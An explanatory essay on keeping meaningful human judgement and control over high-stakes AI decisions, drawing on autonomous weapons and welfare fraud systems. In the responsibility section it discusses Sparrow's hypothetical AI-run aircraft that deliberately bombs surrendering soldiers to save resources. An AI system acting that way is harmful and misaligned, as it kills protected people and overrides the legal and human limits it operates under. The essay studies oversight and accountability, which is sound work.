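# Where human judgement must remain in high-stakes AI decisions

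## How people and AI systems share a decision

Armed forces, hospitals, police forces, banks and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. Human oversight of AI means keeping a person in a position to check, correct or stop what these systems do. The problem predates AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces it to aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where engineers worked on it for decades. Campaigners and diplomats took it up in the early 2010s over weapons that could choose their own targets, and several governments have since written a human role into their rules for AI. Those rules differ on which decisions need a person and what that person must do.

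Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a "decision". From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined higher-risk applications more closely. Two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then dropped the tool before a court could hear the case, as Palmiotto recounts in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024). On that account an officer decided every application, but the tool determined how closely the officer examined it.

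### The steps of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) identified four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For disputes about AI, it helps to separate the recommendation from the choice that follows it, and to add review as a final function.

In one invented case, an armed drone patrols a road behind a front line, and its software identifies a lorry as military. The lorry is olive green and has been following an army convoy. It may be carrying shells, or it may belong to a farmer taking flour to market. In another, a benefits agency's system flags a claimant for fraud because a payroll record shows wages she did not declare. She may have hidden a job, or a former employer may have paid her late for work she did the year before.

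| Step | The lorry | The claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | The drone's cameras film the road | The system collects her claim, bank records and payroll data |
| Classifying | Software labels the vehicle a military lorry | Software scores the claim as probable fraud |
| Recommending | Software proposes the lorry as a target | Software proposes suspending her payments |
| Choosing | An operator, or the software, settles on an attack | An official, or the software, settles on suspension |
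| Acting | The drone fires | The payments stop |
| Reviewing | Analysts study the footage and the wreckage | An official re-examines the file |

Someone who complains that "the AI decided" could mean any of the first five steps. The early steps matter because they limit the options in later ones. If the benefits software writes a summary of the file and leaves out the arrears, the official who reads the summary will probably suspend the payments, and will believe the choice was hers.

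Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated when a system gives an officer a summary, a score or an estimate of the probability of fraud, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive doesn't cover software that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every field, or software that applies a plain legal age limit. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German company SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026).

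AI output that a person should weigh before deciding is usually called decision support, but the person may not actually weigh it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART that graded suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the grade. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), uses HART to illustrate what some scholars call "quasi-automation", in which a person formally decides but the recommendation determines the outcome. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. The EDPS still advises agencies whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it operated alone.

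### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early campaign report against autonomous weapons, divided robotic weapons into three classes by the human's role in that cycle, and people now apply the same terms to all kinds of software. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the particular action.

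One can quickly tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop by asking what happens if they do nothing. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate, without which the process cannot proceed, and the human on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs anyway. The two arrangements are adjacent on an older engineering scale of automation, where the computer acts if the human approves at level five, and the human has a limited time to veto at level six. Baum and Laux argue that this small step is a change of kind, because doing nothing blocks the action at level five but lets it go ahead at level six.

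When an armed drone targets a lorry, the operator's role can decide whether the driver survives. With the operator in the loop, the drone sends her its picture and circles until she approves the strike. If she refuses, the radio link fails, or she has left her desk, the lorry drives on. With the operator on the loop, the drone signals that it will fire in twenty seconds, and she can abort. If she is away from her desk, it fires and kills the driver. With the operator out of the loop, the drone flies without a link, and she learns of the attack afterwards or not at all.

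Weapons that can work in this last way seem to exist. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The operator's role does not depend on the hardware alone. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can fly a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of orders or settings could presumably take the operator out of the loop. The Pentagon's weapon categories match the three loop terms only roughly.

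At the benefits agency, everything happens more slowly. With an official in the loop, the claimant's payments continue until the official has read the flag and signed the suspension. With an official on the loop, the system schedules the suspension for Friday, and the official can remove her name from the week's list before then. With the official out of the loop, the payments stop as soon as her score crosses a threshold. She may be able to appeal, and a person may then correct the decision, but only after the suspension has taken effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on automated decision-making, uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for the review that somebody can request after a solely automated one.

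In practice the labels can mislead. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. According to an assessment it cited, the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it. An official with nine hundred names on Friday's list is not much better able to supervise. A typical definition of "human in the loop" requires only human input "at some level", which *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises as practically meaningless.

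Terms such as "in the loop" are more informative when they refer to a specific action. In an example from Baum and Laux, the driver of a self-driving car is in the loop for lane changes, which she must confirm, and on the loop for the route, which she may override. She is in effect out of the loop for emergency braking, which is over before she could react.

### Decisions people make beforehand

Even the drone that flies without a link to an operator acts on human decisions. Engineers chose the pictures used to train its software to recognise a military lorry. Officials tested and approved the weapon, and a commander authorised it for one stretch of road until dawn. At the benefits agency, somebody chose which records to compare, set the score at which the system flags a claim, and decided that a flag would stop the payments rather than trigger a letter asking for an explanation. That last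 choice may affect the claimant more than anything an official later does with her file.

Sheridan, one of the engineers who proposed the four functions, divided the supervision of a machine into five tasks: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this list to AI agents, which are software that takes many actions on its own to pursue a goal. They keep live intervention but move much of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, because a person who approved every action would lose the benefit of having an agent. The supervisor sets rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then revises them after seeing what it did.

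The United States made a related argument about weapons in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for international talks on autonomous weapons. A force can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. It can also equip the weapon to detect only signals that civilian objects do not normally emit, such as those of enemy radar. Within such limits, the software does not have to make its own legal assessment. Such limits are harder to set on a public road, because lorries carrying flour can look like lorries carrying artillery shells.

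Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that people should exercise control at the time of an attack rather than long before it. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the person using the weapon has to judge that for the specific attack, in surroundings that change quickly. The American paper accepts part of this objection. If the parties agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised a target, the attack becomes "unintended", and US policy therefore required weapons to finish the attack within the time the commander had in mind, or else stop or seek further instructions. A time limit deals reasonably well with ceasefires, but not with a school bus that pulls up beside the lorry ten minutes after the drone takes off.

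### Judgement, control, oversight and accountability

Judgement is the weighing of a particular case, and control is the power to change its outcome. A person can have either without the other. The United States gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgement, because they are "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Members of Ofqual's external advisory group could judge the algorithm but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it, according to the EDPS.

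States disagree over whether to use the word "judgment", "control" or both. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* records that several states want binding language on "judgment and control", while the United States holds to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Others prefer "meaningful human control", but there is no agreement on what conditions that phrase sets.

Oversight means monitoring a system and correcting it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from the task the system helps with. In their hospital example, a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. By the same reasoning, the official who signs benefit suspensions does not become an overseer just by taking part in the decision. A colleague is an overseer if he tracks how many flags turn out to be wrong and can have the threshold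 changed, even if he never opens the claimant's file.

Sources differ in how they use "control" and "oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and apply "oversight" mainly to governance and to finding and remedying failures afterwards. They acknowledge that the distinction depends on how one defines the system's boundaries. A factory line with an inspector at the end can count as an automated process under separate oversight, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Gaube and colleagues and the EDPS use "oversight" more broadly, to include the ability to stop an action in progress.

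Accountability means explaining a decision afterwards and accepting any blame or penalty that is due. It can fall on someone who had no real part in the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. An official would be in that position if the agency printed her name on every suspension letter but gave her no access to the payroll data.

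Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits owes an account of the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is a moral claim, and it leaves open whether a court could punish anyone. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that holding a commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for the acts of a fully autonomous weapon would be difficult and arguably unfair.

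### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is hard to undo and can kill someone, seriously harm them, or take away their liberty, income or legal rights. The stakes are higher when the harm is more severe, is harder to reverse or reaches more people, and when the people affected have less chance to contest the decision.

Lawmakers use similar criteria. *Article 7* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the European Commission to consider all four when it adds to the list of high-risk uses, along with any imbalance of power and whether people can opt out. The Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the human role on four levels of effect, from reversible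 and brief to irreversible and perpetual. As the directive stood in April 2024, a system could decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human had to make the final decision at the two upper ones.

The criteria can conflict. An attack on the lorry is as severe and irreversible as a decision can be, and the driver has no chance to object, but it may kill only one or two people. Suspending one claimant's benefit does less harm, and she can contest it if the agency tells her the reason. But the agency applies the same threshold to every claimant, so one bad setting can produce thousands of wrong suspensions. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021, was a disaster of this sort. Palmiotto stresses that the risk-scoring system did not take the final decisions, yet thousands of families went into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children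 into care.

Later review also achieves less when an action cannot be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that checking such an action afterwards is insufficient if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a person needs some means of intervening in real time, such as a confirmation prompt. In the lorry case, a person must be able to intervene before the drone fires. The deadline for intervening in the claimant's case is harder to determine. The agency can repay her in full a month later, but the money will not restore her flat if she has lost it by then.

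## What makes human judgement meaningful

An official may open the claimant's file while there is still time to save her flat, but only sign it. Most attempts to explain what is missing begin by contrasting judgement with calculation. This contrast owes much to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who in 1966 published ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions.

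### Judgement and calculation

Weizenbaum knew how simple ELIZA was, and he was startled when users grew emotionally involved with it and psychiatrists suggested trying such programs on patients, as Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts. He responded with a 1976 book that separated deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the American Social Science Research Council's summary of his book, describes deciding as a computational activity that somebody can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which also includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A benefits agency can program a rule that stops payments when undeclared wages exceed a certain sum. In Weizenbaum's terms, it would be a choice whether to count wages that arrived a year late against a woman with rent to pay.

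Weizenbaum's objection held even if computers did the work well. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him granting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reviewed Weizenbaum's book as if it had said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to set an upper bound on a computer's intelligence, but argued that this intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs because a computer learns from a different experience of the world. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process.

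So Weizenbaum could accept that today's models can do almost anything and still deny that they should sentence anyone, and better models would not change his answer. But a defendant who expects a fairer sentence from a machine could reasonably ask why the basis of the decision should matter more than the result. Weizenbaum's main reply, that using machines this way would damage people's image of what it is to be human, is hard to test.

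In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning". Reckoning is skill in calculation, and a system can have a great deal of it without any commitment to whether the world is as its calculations represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". For Smith, a system that judges must be able to tell right from wrong and care about the difference. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies this to current chatbots in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. They can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith would therefore deny that a model judges at all, even when its answer is right. He does not limit judgement to humans, though, and a different kind of machine could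 in principle be capable of it.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more bluntly that a language model's "judgment" is only a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and that the model can defend it only by producing more plausible text. That is roughly how a model generates an answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer ignores truth or moral weight, just as describing a judge's firing nerve cells wouldn't prove that the judge does.

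People can also fail to meet Smith's standard. Tired officials do not always care whether a file matches reality, and much office work is what Smith calls reckoning. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, may not accept that moral decisions require more than good information and good calculation. Even someone who accepts Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement has to ask how often people exercise judgement in practice, and what happens when they don't.

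For deciding who should do what, a plainer division may be more useful. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) separates four functions, none of which depends on what a machine cares about:

- Prediction estimates what is true or will happen. The claimant probably had undeclared wages.
- Evaluation compares a case with a criterion. Her file meets the agency's definition of suspected fraud.
- Judgement settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Perhaps the definition should never have covered arrears.
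- Authorisation settles whether those grounds are strong enough to act on. Somebody has to say whether they justify stopping her income before anyone has spoken to her.

A system can do the second job perfectly without anyone doing the third. For example, it can confirm that a file contains every required document even when those documents prove very little.

### How "meaningful human control" began

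The best-known demand for real judgement came from a dispute over a British promise. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group that works on the law of weapons, compared this statement with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law of armed conflict.

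Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a person always sets some of the limits of a weapon's mission. A government could therefore keep a promise of "human control" without anyone considering a particular target. The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

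The requirements rested on a view about law. The doctrine note treated proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, as "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 objected that the rule has no solution of that kind. Nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, and the law leaves the balance to the moral judgement of individual people, who are free to break the rule and choose to follow it.

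The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread quickly, but UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to leave out "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system as a whole, over its critical functions, or over each attack, which are very different demands. For example, an air force that tests a drone thoroughly and can recall it controls the weapon system, even if no one looks at the target before the drone fires.

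### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory of meaningful human control comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they start from the free will debate about what control a person needs over an act to be responsible for it. They adopt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's answer, that the process leading to the act must respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her process, so she can't shift responsibility to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of such a process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

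They call one of them tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To define "respond", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For a system that checks whether children are near a target, two statements must hold:

1. If children were present, the system would register them.
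2. If no children were present, it would not.

A good record is not enough to establish either statement. In one experiment, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got the answers right, but it relied on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Drone software that has learned to associate army convoys with military lorries could be right every night until a farmer drives behind a lorry and it counts him as part of the convoy.

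The reasons that count may come from people other than the operators. A self-driving car should respond to the traffic rules that lawmakers set, and perhaps not to its owner's interpretation of them. Designers can also achieve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, for example by keeping cyclists out of the lane used by a car that cannot deal with them safely.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control when he crashes, but whose responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink.

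A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a contractor builds fraud software that recognises when wages were paid late and does not flag those claimants. It responds to the right reasons in nearly every case, which may well be enough for tracking. Its engineers know it misreads the records of bankrupt firms but assume officials check for this. The officials know they answer for each suspension but believe the software can read any record. Nobody both understands the weakness and feels answerable for it, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and commanders.

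Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. An officer has the drone's test reports on her desk and accepts responsibility for any mistake. She wants to spare civilian vehicles, but the software picks out vehicles painted olive green, including the farmer's lorry.

The theory is about control and largely leaves out whether people use that control well. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is still under meaningful human control under the theory, because it does exactly what she wants and she is plainly to blame.

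### A checklist for the person

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system of people, machines and rules. An agency or an army also needs to know whether the person it has put in the loop can exercise judgement. Six conditions cover most of the requirements in the literature.

- She has information that does not come from the machine's output. Article 36 asks for knowledge of the target area as well as the reason why the system suggested the target. An official who sees only a score and a summary cannot discover that the arrears are missing.
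- She has enough time. Article 36 says that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need "specific timely consideration". An official with nine hundred names to clear in a working day of seven and a half hours has thirty seconds for each.
- She is competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a demanding list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained.
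- She has authority to refuse. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- She pays no penalty for refusing. The support here is less direct. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse a person from responsibility, and Weizenbaum wrote that civil courage is often hardest where the fear is only a petty one about one's career. An agency that marks officials down for every flag they reject makes their judgement depend on such courage.
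- Her decision changes what happens. A briefing for members of parliament by Article 36 (2015) says that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone may be able to influence part of a process while the parts that matter more morally stay out of her reach.

When several of these are missing, it is unfair to blame the person, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect that courts would also find it difficult to do so.

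Meeting all six does not make a decision correct. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He had trained people, several sources of information and full authority, though after twenty hours of fighting he can't have had much time. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he would still leave the decision in close ground combat to a person. A sceptic could take the same story as evidence for letting AI decide. The checklist can establish that a person really made a decision,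 but experiments are needed to find out how often such decisions are right.

### Three hard cases

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the Tornado case, a person was in the loop. According to the British military inquiry, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft appeared to be heading towards the battery, and the system received no friendly identification signal from it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had the authority to hold fire, and doing so would have saved the Tornado, so the arrangement passes two of the six tests but fails most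 of the others. The crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. No superior threatened to punish them for waiting, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

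The F/A-18 shootdown raises a different problem. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A command post ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved exercised some judgement, and it was cautious, but they did not understand what their order would do.

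A high rate of agreement proves little about the judgement of an official who approves every recommendation, or of the police officers who frequently followed HART's grades. Nozick's test, which applies to people as well as to machines, is whether the official would refuse a flag if it were wrong. Her agency could find out by slipping files with known errors into her queue. If she catches them, her run of approvals reflects judgement. If she approves them too, she is only pressing a button, as in Article 36's example. The remaining conditions may explain why, since she may have only thirty seconds per file or a manager who counts her refusals. Experiments have measured how reviewers behave in such conditions.

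Scholars disagree about whether a commander who authorises a drone at ten in the evening, six hours before it finds the lorry, has enough control over the attack. Peter Asaro, among others, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use the weapon only where they can expect it to act as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not have to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. In 2018 they concluded that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

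The commander does well on the checklist for time, authority and effect, but poorly on information. At ten o'clock she knows about the road but nothing about this lorry. That matters less at sea, where a ship's defensive guns may meet little except incoming missiles. Article 36 acknowledged that the case for such systems depends on the operator understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the systems run. On a public road, the commander has judged a category of vehicle and left the software to pick out the particular one. She judged the mission when she authorised it, but she couldn't judge whether killing this driver is proportionate.

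### The charge of vagueness

Critics say that "meaningful" is too vague to apply, and that governments can all endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" because each can interpret it as it likes. Britain's record gives them some support, since it promised human control for years without saying what that involved. Before talks in 2017, it admitted that a working definition of "human control" was "an essential first step", an admission Article 36 welcomed in *UK government*. Britain's later defence AI strategy instead rejected weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* found this change significant but short on detail. The philosophical theory is also open to interpretation. Tracking requires "sufficient" response to the "relevant" reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different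 values will disagree about both. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found another ambiguity that he thought needed to be resolved for system designers.

The usual reply is that law relies on imprecise words like "meaningful". Drivers must take reasonable care, though no statute lists every careless act. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without giving a number. Someone could easily satisfy a precise rule, such as a minimum of sixty seconds per target, by staring at a screen for a minute and then pressing the button. A broader standard lets a court ask whether that person was really deciding.

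This reply is sound but incomplete. "Reasonable" has a usable meaning largely because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents and published their reasons. A benefits claimant can take her case to a tribunal, and data protection law already makes regulators and judges ask whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful. Hardly anyone can challenge a military attack in this way. Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. With so few public rulings, a military standard needs to specify more in advance, beginning with UNIDIR's question of whether control applies to the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

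## The arguments for keeping a human decision

All these standards assume that a person should make the decision. People give four reasons for this: machines make mistakes that a person would catch, somebody has to answer for the harm, a machine cannot understand what it takes from the person it kills, and people can refuse orders that a machine would carry out. Philosophers have developed these arguments mainly for weapons, so they discuss cases like the lorry driver's more than cases like the benefits claimant's.

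### Reliability

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has used the reliability argument against fully autonomous weapons. In full, it runs:

1. An army should decide whom to kill by the process that makes the fewest grave mistakes.
2. Machines make mistakes that no competent person would make.
3. A person who must approve each attack catches more of those mistakes than she adds of her own.
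4. Therefore a person must approve each attack.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines make strange mistakes, such as taking a husky for a wolf, but it is much less certain that a person would catch them. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did not catch their system's mistake. People also make mistakes, including some that a machine would avoid.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a case for autonomous weapons on those human mistakes. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can have better sensors than a person and combine more information before firing. It also need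 not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. That tendency may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots working alongside soldiers could report any crimes they observed.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that all of them should be treated as insurgents.

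These figures seriously weaken the assumption that human decisions are lawful. But they include no data on robots, and Arkin conceded in 2010 that "daunting problems" remained. Nobody had worked out how to turn the law of war into rules a machine could apply in real time, or how to make software tell combatants from civilians better than people can. Some of his reasons also support remote control as much as autonomy. A drone operator thousands of miles away is also out of danger and can also hold her fire. Arkin answers that distance makes killing feel less real, and he cites reports that faulted drone crews for civilian deaths.

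Arkin mostly compares a robot with a frightened or angry soldier on the ground. The reliability argument depends on a different comparison, between a drone that fires by itself and the same drone when an operator has to approve. Only experiments can show which makes fewer mistakes, and the result may differ between a quiet road and a crowded one. If approval added more errors than it removed, the argument would count against requiring it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for the guilt that stays with someone who does wrong for a good reason.

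### Responsibility

If a drone kills a farmer, his family will want to know who is to blame. For most machines, the answer is the manufacturer or the operator. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this doesn't hold for machines that learn, because nobody can predict, even in principle, what they will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

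The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought that armies, at least, should give them up. His argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) has this form:

1. An army fights justly only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon chooses its own targets, we cannot fairly hold its designers or its commander responsible for the choice.
3. We cannot hold the weapon responsible either.
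4. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers even though it has detected their surrender. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. They also built it to learn from experience, so blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft really chooses, the less the commander controls what it does and the less fair it is to punish her. An officer who orders an artillery barrage, by contrast, answers for shells that land in the wrong place, because shells do not choose their targets. Punishing the aircraft itself would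 make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to pity. But then losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier, and armies would have no moral reason to send it in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be blamed. He defends the first premise on grounds of respect, arguing that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin" and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that war crimes would be impossible to prosecute if nobody could be held responsible. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody can answer.

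Sparrow agrees that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to drop it, because battles are speeding up and enemies can jam the radio link between weapon and operator. He also doubts that approval always solves the problem. For example, a fighter pilot may have to rely on software that marks each aircraft on her display as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, she still made the decision, but it is doubtful whether she should take the blame.

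In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller use the case of the child soldiers to reject the claim that nobody is responsible for the weapon's choice. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. They argue that it is negligent to hand a weapon to a person or machine that is not quite competent to use it.

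Simpson and Müller do accept a different gap. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the extra money needed to make the bridge strong enough to survive could do more good elsewhere. They call the required level of reliability the system's tolerance level. If the right tolerance level for an autonomous weapon allowed it to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for those deaths, provided that the regulators, engineers and commanders had all done their jobs.

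Civilians might object that they never agreed to such a risk, and that the weapon protects the other side's soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller answer by extending an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die, and a government can choose one of four policies.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
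|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it looks wrong because it makes a million people five times less safe to benefit the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G, but war has no equivalent, because a robot removes all the risk to the soldier it replaces. Autonomous weapons would therefore resemble G as long as they made civilians safer too. Simpson and Müller require that a civilian's risk of unjust death be lower from an army with autonomous weapons than from an all-human army, and as low as technology allows.

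This answer is persuasive if the war would happen anyway, but Sparrow asks whether robot weapons will affect how readily states go to war. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may fight more often, and civilians could then be in more danger overall even if each operation were safer. Simpson and Müller have also in effect turned much of the question about blame back into one about reliability. If an operator's approval would lower the risk to civilians, an army that left her out would fail the requirement to make that risk as low as possible.

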